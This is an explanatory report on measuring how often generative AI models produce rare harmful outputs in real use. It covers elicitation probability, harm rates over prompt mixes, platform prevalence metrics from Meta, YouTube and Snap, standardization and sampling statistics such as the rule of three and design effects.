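# Estimating how often a generative model produces rare harmful outputs in deployment

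## What does it mean to say how often a model produces harmful output?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other content in response to an input, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative language models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive or otherwise harmful replies. This training usually works, but the remaining failures matter because so many people use the models. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, says it has more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a model gives a billion answers a day, a failure that occurs once in a million answers occurs about a thousand times a day.

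The rate of harmful output needs a definition before anyone can measure it. "Two harmful outputs per million" could mean per million messages or per million conversations. It could apply to typical users or to people trying to make the model produce harmful output, and it could count what the model wrote or only what users saw after filtering.

### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal 9,999 times and usable instructions for a crime once. Developers can make the software always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding), but a test run this way shows only one of the many answers users could receive.

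In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful questions from a public test set. Under greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic grader judged the answers, so some of those counted as harmful may be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged harmless answers at a rate of one in 10,000, that alone would mark about 63% of the questions as producing a harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader erred less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

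The chance that one given prompt yields a harmful output when the model answers it once is the prompt's elicitation probability, a term from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For a prompt x it is written p(x):

p(x) = the probability that B(o) = 1, where o is one answer drawn at random from the model's possible answers to x.

The rule B assigns 1 to an answer that counts as harmful and 0 to one that does not. In practice, the rule is applied by a grader, who may be a person or another model. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity for answers up to a fixed length and call it "harmful reachability". It is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful answers. They compared four models, none of which gave a harmful answer to any of 100 test requests under greedy decoding. The estimated reachability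 was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times without any intent to deceive. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" For the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. So the probability for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts, let alone for everything that users type.

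### From prompts to a harm rate

The mix of inputs that a model receives, with the share of each kind, is its prompt distribution. The harm rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over that distribution. If D(x) is the share of prompt x in the traffic, then

harm rate = Σ D(x) · p(x),

with the sum running over all prompts. The formula has two ingredients, and only p(x) describes the model. D(x) describes the people who use it.

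In an invented example, an assistant answers three kinds of messages, totaling 1 billion a week. Ordinary messages ask for recipes, code or help with an email. Sensitive messages touch on subjects such as self-harm, weapons or sex, usually for innocent reasons. Adversarial messages are deliberate attempts to get harmful output. For simplicity, all messages of the same kind have the same elicitation probability.

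| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Messages per week | p(x) | Expected harmful outputs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 990,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 99 |
| Sensitive | 0.99% | 9,900,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 990 |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| All | 100% | 1,000,000,000 | 2.1 in 1 million (average) | 2,089 |

The harm rate is about 2.1 per million messages, or about 2,090 harmful outputs a week. Nearly half of them come from the adversarial 0.01% of traffic. Ordinary messages make up almost all traffic, but eliminating harmful outputs on them would reduce the weekly count by less than 5%. If adversarial messages doubled to 0.02% of traffic, the count would rise by almost half, to about 3,090, without any change to the model.

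Published figures also depend on the choice of prompts. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document on safety testing, OpenAI forecast that 0.07% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would break the company's rules on sexual content in ordinary ChatGPT use. A month later, OpenAI tested an updated Sol on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. About one answer in twelve broke the rules on sexual content, more than a hundred times the forecast rate (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). The two versions of Sol differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap plausibly comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic.

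A rate for "ordinary use" must specify which use it covers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated rates for OpenAI's models from the chats of users who allow the company to use their data for model improvement. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and traffic from outside developers' software, so their rates apply only to the remaining chats. In those chats, the rate of a given misbehavior often changed more from week to week under one model than it did when a new model replaced the old one, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

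### Rate, count, chance and worst case

Statements about rare harm often slide between four quantities, each of which answers a different question.

The harm rate is an average per message, and it can be used to compare models or periods if the prompt distribution stays the same. Multiplying the rate by the number of messages n gives the expected number of harmful outputs, which measures the burden on users. In the example, the rate is 2.1 per million messages and the expected number is 2,089 a week. If traffic doubled while the model and the mix of prompts stayed the same, the expected number would double and the rate would not change.

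The chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. Each bracket is the chance that one message passes without harm, so their product is the chance that all of them do. This quantity is easy to confuse with the expected number, because the two nearly coincide when both are small. Angell and colleagues equate them in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time. The expected number there is indeed 1 a day. The chance of at least one is 63%, because some days bring two or three harmful outputs and others bring none.

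For common harms at large scale, the chance of at least one harmful output is useless as a measure. In the example, it is indistinguishable from 100% and would remain so if the model became ten times safer. The measure is useful for harms so grave that a single case matters. Suppose such an output occurs at a rate of 1 in 10 billion messages. At a billion messages a week, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. Over a year at the same volume, the expected number is 5.2 and the chance exceeds 99%.

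The risk of the worst prompt is the highest p(x) among the messages that arrive. In the example it is 1 in 100, since all adversarial messages are alike. In real traffic p(x) varies widely, and a larger volume of messages tends to contain a higher maximum, which is why Jones and colleagues try to forecast it from small tests. The worst prompt matters most when one person can find it and use it repeatedly, or pass it on. Its p(x) is a poor guide to the average, because a model could have a prompt with p(x) = 0.9 and still have a very low harm rate if almost nobody ever types that prompt.

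Jones and colleagues also define a "behavior frequency", the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 1 in 1,000, the behavior frequency in the example is 0.01%, or 100 per million. This is almost 50 times the harm rate of 2.1 per million for the same week of traffic, so a reader who saw the two figures in separate documents could easily think they described different models.

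### Per message, per conversation or per user

A rate also needs a unit. Suppose the billion messages in the example come from 50 million users who hold 200 million conversations of five messages each. If every harmful output falls in a different conversation and reaches a different user, the rate is 2.1 per million messages, 10 per million conversations and 42 per million users per week. Harmful outputs are rarely spread so evenly, because people who try to break a model tend to keep trying. If 100 persistent users received all 1,000 of the adversarial outputs, the rate per message would stay the same, but the number of affected users would fall to 1,189, or 24 per million.

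An estimate of how often something occurs can depend heavily on whether it counts messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% and 0.15%. These percentages count signs of distress or dependence in conversations, not harmful answers from the model, but they show that the unit alone can change a figure by a factor of five to seven.

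Sometimes the type of harm determines which unit to count. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They judged each conversation as a whole because a single reply may look harmless even when it is one of fifty that each endorse a little more of a conspiracy theory. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. This figure measures potential rather than actual harm, because the researchers could seldom observe what users went on to believe or do.

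In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns, where a turn is one reply. The forecast has a unit, the turn, and a stated rule for what counts as a violation, the company's own harassment policy. At a billion turns a week, this rate would mean 86,000 violations a week, so the invented example is modest by comparison.

### Before and after the safeguards

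There are usually safeguards between a model and its users. A developer may run a classifier, a smaller program that scans each answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous, or may send sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. The model-level rate is the harm rate before these safeguards act on the output, and the system-level rate is the harm rate in the output that reaches users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) distinguishes the model's own violation rate from the rate in real use. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs, on its own, would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected the rate in real use to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of the violations, but it did not estimate how much lower. The drop from 47 to the 8.6 forecast for GPT-5.6 does not establish a fivefold improvement,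 because the two estimates use conversations from different periods and OpenAI significantly changed its estimation procedure between them.

Applying one general reduction to a model-level rate does not give the system-level rate, because safeguards catch some kinds of harm better than others. The invented assistant has had no filter so far, so its two rates are the same. Suppose it gains a filter that stops 99% of the harmful outputs to ordinary and sensitive messages but only half of those to adversarial messages, whose senders may have worked out how to get past it. About 511 harmful outputs a week would remain, 98% of them going to adversarial users, and the system-level rate would be about a quarter of the model-level rate.

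### Why small tests miss rare harm

Safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A tester who drew 1,000 messages at random from the example's traffic would have a 0.2% chance of seeing any harmful output. The sample would probably contain no adversarial messages. If the model were ten times as harmful, the chance would still be about 2%, so finding no harmful output would barely help the tester tell the two models apart. With 100,000 messages, the chance of seeing any harmful output from the original model rises to 19%.

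Much larger samples make it possible to measure lower rates, but they also have a limit. In research by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million past conversations. The company's accompanying summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the experiments were limited to behaviors that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. The example's harm rate, about once in 480,000, is below that limit.

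Testers can get around the shortage by choosing prompts that are likely to cause harmful outputs, but even these may produce none in testing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after perhaps a million in real use. When the chosen prompts do produce harmful outputs, they give the rate for those prompts rather than for real traffic. A thousand adversarial prompts put to the invented assistant would yield about ten harmful outputs, or 1%, which is roughly 4,800 times its harm rate. To calculate the harm rate from that 1%, the tester would need to know what share of real messages are adversarial and how often the model produces harmful output on the rest.

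## How do platforms measure prevalence, and does the method carry over?

A sample of real use avoids the bias of hand-picked prompts, and social media companies have drawn such samples for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published regular figures on rule-breaking content since May 2018. The company says its most important metric is prevalence, the share of all content views that went to rule-breaking content.

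### Sampling views and labeling them

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, which covers the last quarter of 2021, describes how Meta calculates prevalence. Meta samples views from across Facebook or Instagram, at random or by dividing the views into groups and sampling within each group. Reviewers decide whether the content in each sampled view breaks a rule. At least two people check every item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta uses their decisions to estimate the number of views that showed violating content, then divides that number by the estimated total number of views. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content.

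The sample leaves out some languages and covers only the parts of the apps that account for more than 90% of views. For the rarest violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. At the end of 2021, it reported that terrorist propaganda made up "at most 0.05%" of Facebook views, which would also be true if the real figure were a thousand times lower.

Meta counts views because it holds that content causes harm by being seen. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019), Facebook compares the metric to an air-quality reading, which gives the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts break the rules and all the posts together draw 1 million views. The rate per post is 1%, but prevalence depends on how many views the ten posts draw. It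 is 0.01% if they draw 100 views in total, and about 30% if one of them draws 300,000.

### Why removals and user reports cannot replace the sample

Platforms also publish how much content they remove, but these counts are hard to interpret. Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a rise in removals of hate speech could mean more hate speech, more moderation or a change in the rules. In a risk assessment required by the EU's Digital Services Act, Meta reported that Facebook removed 6.8 million pieces of content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025. Chapman and Steinberg ask in *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute study, whether that is "a lot or a little" on a service with more than 3 billion monthly users. The unit of counting is also arbitrary. When Meta removes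 a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, but it counts the same post on Instagram as one.

Another common figure is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this rate rose from 23.6% to more than 97%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If a platform removed 100 posts and found 97 of them itself, its proactive rate would be 97% whether it had missed ten other posts or ten thousand.

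Removals become more informative alongside a sample. Wei and colleagues note that dividing the violations a platform acted on by the estimated total gives the recall of its moderation, the share of violations it catches. The two numbers must use the same unit, but removals are counts of posts while Meta's prevalence is a rate per view, so an outsider cannot simply combine them.

User reports have different weaknesses. *How Pinterest Built a Real-Time Radar for Violative Content using AI* explains that stigma discourages people from reporting some harms, such as self-harm, and that rare categories produce too few reports to show a trend. People who go looking for harmful content do not report it.

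Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the harms users report most often are not always the ones they view most often. In the second half of 2025, users of Snap's messaging app, Snapchat, filed about 4.5 million reports of harassment and bullying and 310,000 reports about weapons. Yet weapons content accounted for 0.00251% of views, more than twice the 0.00097% for harassment. Some of the harassment may have occurred in text chats, which a rate based on views of Snaps and Stories would not cover. Users also filed 795,000 reports of false information. Snap acted on fewer than 1 in 100 of these, and the view rate for false information rounds to zero.

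### What the published rates show

Most rates are stable in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta says it achieved this by using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributes these increases to "real world events".

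If news events lead people to post and watch more violent footage, prevalence can rise while the platform's rules and enforcement stay the same. Meta gives this explanation without publishing figures that show how much of the rise came from events and how much from enforcement.

YouTube and Snap publish a "violative view rate", which is also a share of views. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and leaves out spam. The first rate YouTube (2021) released was 0.16–0.18%. The NZ Herald reported that the rate had been 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017, and that YouTube would not disclose the total number of views behind the percentage. At 0.16–0.18%, every billion views would include 1.6 to 1.8 million views of violating videos.

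| Platform | Period | What the rate covers | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Second quarter of 2026 | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook | Second quarter of 2026 | Violent and graphic content | 0.20–0.21% |
| YouTube | Last quarter of 2020 | All rules except spam | 0.16–0.18% |
| Snapchat | Second half of 2025 | All rules | About 0.01% |

These figures can't be used to rank the platforms by safety, because they cover different rules, products and years. Snap also words its definition differently, as the share of views that "contained content found to violate our Community Guidelines". If this means only the violations that Snap caught, the rate leaves out the ones it missed, and counting those is the main reason to draw a random sample.

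### When the measurement changes and the content does not

A prevalence figure depends on the people who label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported two increases in prevalence. Measured nudity rose on Instagram because Meta had improved its measurement, and the company said actual views had not increased. Violent and graphic content rose on Facebook because Meta had changed its enforcement to reduce mistaken removals. Readers could not have told from the rates alone which increase was real.

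The problem grew in the following quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported higher rates of nudity and graphic violence on both platforms, and of bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases "largely" to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how reviewers labeled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the same reason for a rise of about half in measured nudity on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a similar case. Retrained reviewers could relabel an old sample to show how much of a rise comes from the training, but Meta included no such comparison in these announcements.

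The fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026 calls for similar caution, because a change in measurement could have contributed to it. In March 2026 Meta said that it had begun using AI tools to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The lower rate appeared in those reports. Meta credits better enforcement, which may also be right.

Rule changes have the same effect. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised its violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Platforms also make ordinary errors. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists a bug that put irrelevant data into the prevalence samples but did not significantly affect the results, and another that led the company to slightly overestimate the prevalence of fake accounts in early 2024. Meta also revised the rate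 of graphic violence on Facebook for the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%.

These changes make comparisons over long periods unreliable. The rate of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.03–0.04% at the end of 2021 and roughly six times that by mid-2026. In between, Meta retrained its reviewers more than once and loosened its enforcement, so users may not have seen six times as much of this content.

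### What outsiders have checked

Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of seven academics, to assess its metrics. The members received a fixed fee before they began, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019). The company gave them confidential details of how it sampled and labeled content. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Radha Iyengar Plumb, then Facebook's head of product policy research, reports that the panel considered the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to the way police forces measure crime. Police statistics also cover the number of victims and offenders, and the panel wanted Facebook to add comparable figures. Its 15 recommendations included publishing rates for particular parts of the world and data on the accuracy of enforcement.

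Ernst & Young examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded in May 2022 that Meta had calculated them properly in all material respects. The firm gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labeled content correctly, and it warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results. The audit therefore covered the controls and the arithmetic, but not the judgments that changed the figures in 2025.

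According to Social Media Today, a complaint on behalf of 33 US states accused Meta of hiding how often users encountered harm. Meta had reported that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, but in an internal survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

Both sets of figures could be accurate. If about 10.5 of every 10,000 views show hate speech and these views fall evenly across users, a person who sees 200 items has a 19% chance of seeing hate speech at least once. Respondents may also have used a broader definition of it than Meta's reviewers. The complaint still identifies a real omission, because a rate per view does not measure how many people were affected. Meta makes this distinction in a companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, where someone who sees the same post every morning for a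 week counts as seven views but one viewer.

Companies often know more than they publish. In *Measuring Risk II*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the EU risk assessments of Snap and YouTube with documents from US lawsuits. They found that both companies had extensive internal data on risks and safeguards but did not turn it into findings that regulators or the public could use.

### What changes when a model generates the content

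The basic calculation carries over to generative models. A company can estimate the harm rate in real use by sampling answers instead of views, having graders label them and reporting the share that break its rules. The estimate is harder to interpret than a platform's, because a model creates content on request rather than distributing content that already exists.

A platform can remove a post after a thousand views and prevent a million more. Facebook's explanation of prevalence includes views that happen before anyone detects a post or while it waits for review, and faster moderation reduces both. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so removing an answer after that person has read it achieves little, and most safeguards have to act before the answer appears. Platforms can also look for copies of known material, as Snap does with illegal images, but this works less well for a model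 that writes a new answer each time.

Each answer has a single viewer, which simplifies the measurement because the rate per answer and the rate per view are the same. The two rates differ when users share what the model made. If a million people watch a harmful generated video on a social platform, it counts a million times toward that platform's prevalence but once toward the model's harm rate.

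Using prevalence to measure harm also assumes that the viewer is the person at risk. This is reasonable when a chatbot insults a user or encourages self-harm. It makes less sense when a user asks for help with a fraud and gets it, because reading the answer does not hurt the user and the damage depends on what the user does next. A simple harm rate counts this answer the same as an insult. User reports are also less useful here than on a platform, because someone who asked for harmful material is unlikely to report it and a private chat has no other viewers who might object.

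Sometimes the victim never uses the product. "Nudify" apps use AI to make fake nude images of real people without their consent. Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for such apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026. A sample of the apps' output could show how many images break a rule, but not how many people they hurt, because a thousand images might show a thousand people or only one.

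Users of both platforms and chatbots adapt to what works, but a chatbot lets them test a new approach in seconds. Each adversarial message to the invented assistant has a 1 in 100 chance of success, so a user who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The user can then reuse the successful wording or publish it. A prompt's share of traffic, D(x), can therefore rise because its elicitation probability, p(x), is high, so the two parts of the harm-rate formula are not independent.

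Users' persistence can also cancel out improvements. Suppose every adversarial user keeps trying until the first success and then stops. If the developer makes each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, these users will send ten times as many messages on average and get the same number of harmful answers. Many real users would give up sooner, so the improvement would still help, but by less than expected from the tests.

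Finally, a company can sample only the conversations that it keeps and is allowed to analyze. For example, the rates that Williams and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's models exclude temporary chats and business accounts. Excluded conversations may be riskier than the rest. Suppose the invented assistant's developer can analyze 90% of the ordinary and sensitive messages but only half of the adversarial ones, because people planning misuse prefer chats that leave no record. The harm rate among the messages it can analyze would be 1.6 per million, while the rate among all messages is 2.1. Taking a larger sample of the same chats would not correct this error.

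### Risky prompts and bad answers

An analyst who sorts prompts into kinds can measure separately how often users send risky prompts and how often the model answers them badly. OpenAI's estimates of how many messages show signs of psychosis or mania, for example, describe only the users. With prompts grouped by kind, the harm-rate formula becomes

harm rate = Σ wₖ · rₖ,

where wₖ is the share of messages of kind k, and rₖ is the share of answers to those messages that are harmful.

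Suppose the adversarial share of the invented assistant's traffic rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, perhaps because a video about tricking chatbots becomes popular. The extra messages replace ordinary ones, so the total stays at 1 billion a week.

| Kind of message | rₖ | Messages before | Harmful outputs before | Messages after | Harmful outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 10 million | 990,000,000 | 99 | 989,800,000 | 99 |
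| Sensitive | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900,000 | 990 | 9,900,000 | 990 |
| Adversarial | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| All | | 1,000,000,000 | 2,089 | 1,000,000,000 | 4,089 |

The harm rate rises from 2.1 to 4.1 per million because users' behavior changed, much as news events changed what people saw on Facebook. The model is the same, but someone who saw only the two rates might conclude that a new version had made the assistant twice as dangerous.

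### Comparing models on a reference mix

Statisticians have a standard solution to this kind of problem. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its people are healthier at every age. To compare the two fairly, statisticians apply each country's death rate at each age to the same fixed population. A developer can do the same with a reference mix, a fixed prompt distribution on which different models or periods can be compared:

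standardized rate = Σ Rₖ · rₖ,

where Rₖ is the share of kind k in the reference mix. The rates rₖ still come from the model and period under study.

If the original traffic is the reference mix, the old model has a standardized rate of 2.1 per million both before and after the surge in adversarial messages. Suppose the developer releases a new model during the surge that gives harmful answers to only 1 in 200 adversarial messages.

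| Model and traffic | Harm rate in real use, per million | Standardized rate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.01% adversarial | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Old model, 0.03% adversarial | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| New model, 0.03% adversarial | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Between the first row and the last, the rate in real use rises by about a quarter while the standardized rate falls by about a quarter. Users as a group therefore received more harmful outputs, even though the new model is safer than the old one on the same mix of prompts.

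The two causes together add 0.5 per million in real use, but the amount attributed to each depends on which change comes first. If the traffic changes first, it adds 2.0 and the new model then removes 1.5. If the model changes first, it removes 0.5 and the traffic then adds 1.0. The new model prevents more harmful outputs when there are more adversarial messages, so a report that assigns an amount to each cause must state which order it used.

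Standardization also hides important information, most obviously the actual number of harmful outputs. With the old model, the surge adds 2,000 harmful outputs a week without changing the standardized rate. A company that published only this rate could describe its product as equally safe while the number of harmful outputs nearly doubled.

The choice of reference mix can change which model looks safer. A competitor might perform as well as the old model on ordinary messages but fail on 1 in 200 adversarial messages and 1.6 in 10,000 sensitive ones. On the original mix, its rate would be 2.2 per million, slightly worse than the old model's 2.1. On the mix with 0.03% adversarial messages, its rate would be 3.2 per million, clearly better than the old model's 4.1. A developer that selects the reference mix after seeing the results can choose the one that favors its model.

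Changes within a category cause a different error. If a successful jailbreak spreads among adversarial users, the share of their messages that produce harmful answers might rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The standardized rate would jump from 2.1 to 6.1 per million, and the model would appear to have gotten worse when only the prompts had changed. Narrower categories reduce this error but leave fewer messages in each. Entirely new uses are also a problem, because they have no weight in a reference mix that the developer fixed before they existed.

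Sometimes the model itself contributes to the change in traffic. If a model becomes known as easy to misuse, more people will try to misuse it. Standardization attributes these extra attempts to users and removes them from the comparison, although a more resistant model might have attracted fewer of them.

A developer also needs a reliable rate for each kind of prompt, but a random sample of 100,000 messages to the hypothetical assistant would include only about ten adversarial ones. Pinterest deals with a similar shortage by drawing weighted samples, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes.

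## How can a rare harm be counted in live traffic?

The most direct method is uniform sampling, which gives every logged message the same chance of selection. A rare harm may not appear in the sample, so the developer needs to know what to conclude if it doesn't and how to draw a more informative sample. We assume for now that the graders make no mistakes, although when a harm is very rare, even a few false alarms can distort the result.

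### What a uniform sample can establish

If a developer draws n messages independently from traffic with harm rate r, the number of harmful outputs in the sample, K, follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · r^k · (1 − r)^(n − k).

If r is the rate of harmful outputs per message, a sample of n messages contains n · r harmful outputs on average. The invented assistant produces 2.1 harmful outputs per million messages, so a sample of 200,000 messages contains 0.42 on average. The chance that the sample contains none is (1 − r)^n, or 0.66.

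The natural estimate of the rate is K/n. With n = 200,000 messages, it can only be a multiple of 5 per million, so it can't come close to the true value.

| Harmful outputs in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated rate, per million | Exact 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0 | 0–18.4 |
| 1 | 28% | 5 | 0.13–27.9 |
| 2 | 6% | 10 | 1.2–36.1 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 15 or more | Starts at 3.1 or higher |

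The intervals come from the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method. The upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting the observed count or lower, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting the observed count or higher. When the count is zero, the lower limit is zero.

The standard error measures the estimate's typical distance from the true rate and equals √(r(1 − r)/n). Here it is 3.2 per million, more than the rate itself. For rare events, the standard error as a share of the rate is about 1/√(n · r), so precision depends almost entirely on how many harmful outputs the sample contains. To get the standard error down to 10% of the rate, the developer would need about 100 harmful outputs and would have to label 48 million outputs to find them.

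### When the sample contains no harm

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the count is zero. Both terms are then zero, and as *SignalCount* (2026) points out, an interval from zero to zero would claim a certainty that the sample cannot support. The better approach is to ask how high the rate could be before an empty sample became implausible. For a 95% upper bound, the condition is

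(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 200,000 messages, the bound is 15 per million. The table gives 18.4 because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. *SignalCount* describes a service that estimates how many records match a description. The service uses a 90% bound of 2.3/n but never reports an upper limit below 1%, which would be too high for harms measured in parts per million.

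A sample of 200,000 messages with no harmful outputs therefore rules out rates above 15 per million, about seven times the assistant's true rate, but it does not make a rate near zero much more likely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the weight of such a result by comparing its probability under two hypotheses. If the assistant were half as harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs would be 0.81 instead of 0.66. The result therefore lowers the odds of the higher rate, relative to the lower one, by only 19%. By Kaur's formula, the developer would need about 660,000 messages without a harmful output to halve those odds, and 2.2 million to cut them to a tenth. Even then, the result would hold only for the prompt distribution sampled.

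Some calculations, such as expressing a forecast's error as a ratio, need a single estimate above zero. Williams and colleagues used (K + ½)/(n + 1), known as Jeffreys smoothing, where K is the number of harmful outputs found in a sample of n. A sample of 200,000 with no harmful outputs then gives an estimate of 2.5 per million. This is close to the assistant's true rate only by coincidence, because a perfectly safe model would get the same estimate.

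An audit needs more than one occurrence to find a type of misbehavior that nobody has defined in advance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of OpenAI's traffic would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could rule out only new types with a rate of at least 28.6 per million, at which a type would appear 20 times on average. The invented assistant's entire harm rate is about a fourteenth of that threshold.

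Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and found them in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. They detected no conversation in which a user had taken on a distorted value judgment, so the rule of three would put the rate of detectable cases below 2 per million conversations. But they warn that users who regret following the model's advice may never return to the chat to mention it. A larger sample would lower the bound on detectable cases, but it would not help estimate how many cases never appear in the chat.

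### Messages from the same user or conversation

The binomial formula assumes independent draws, but messages from the same conversation are not independent. After one harmful answer, the next answer is more likely to be harmful too, because the same person is pursuing the same subject and the model is responding to its own earlier answers. A second message from the same conversation therefore adds less information than a message from a different conversation.

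Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance under independent draws. For clusters of m messages it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes. If the answers in a cluster are unrelated, each one counts in full. If they always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation. With clusters of 25 prompts and a ρ of only 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% wider, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

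Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how strongly neighboring turns resemble each other in 202 conversations with chatbots. The 11,639 pairs of turns carried as much information as 10,394 independent pairs for one family of measures, but as few as 435 for running totals, which include earlier turns by definition. The conversations came from only five users and none of the measures was a rare harm, so the results show how much the loss of information can vary but can't be used to correct estimates from other data.

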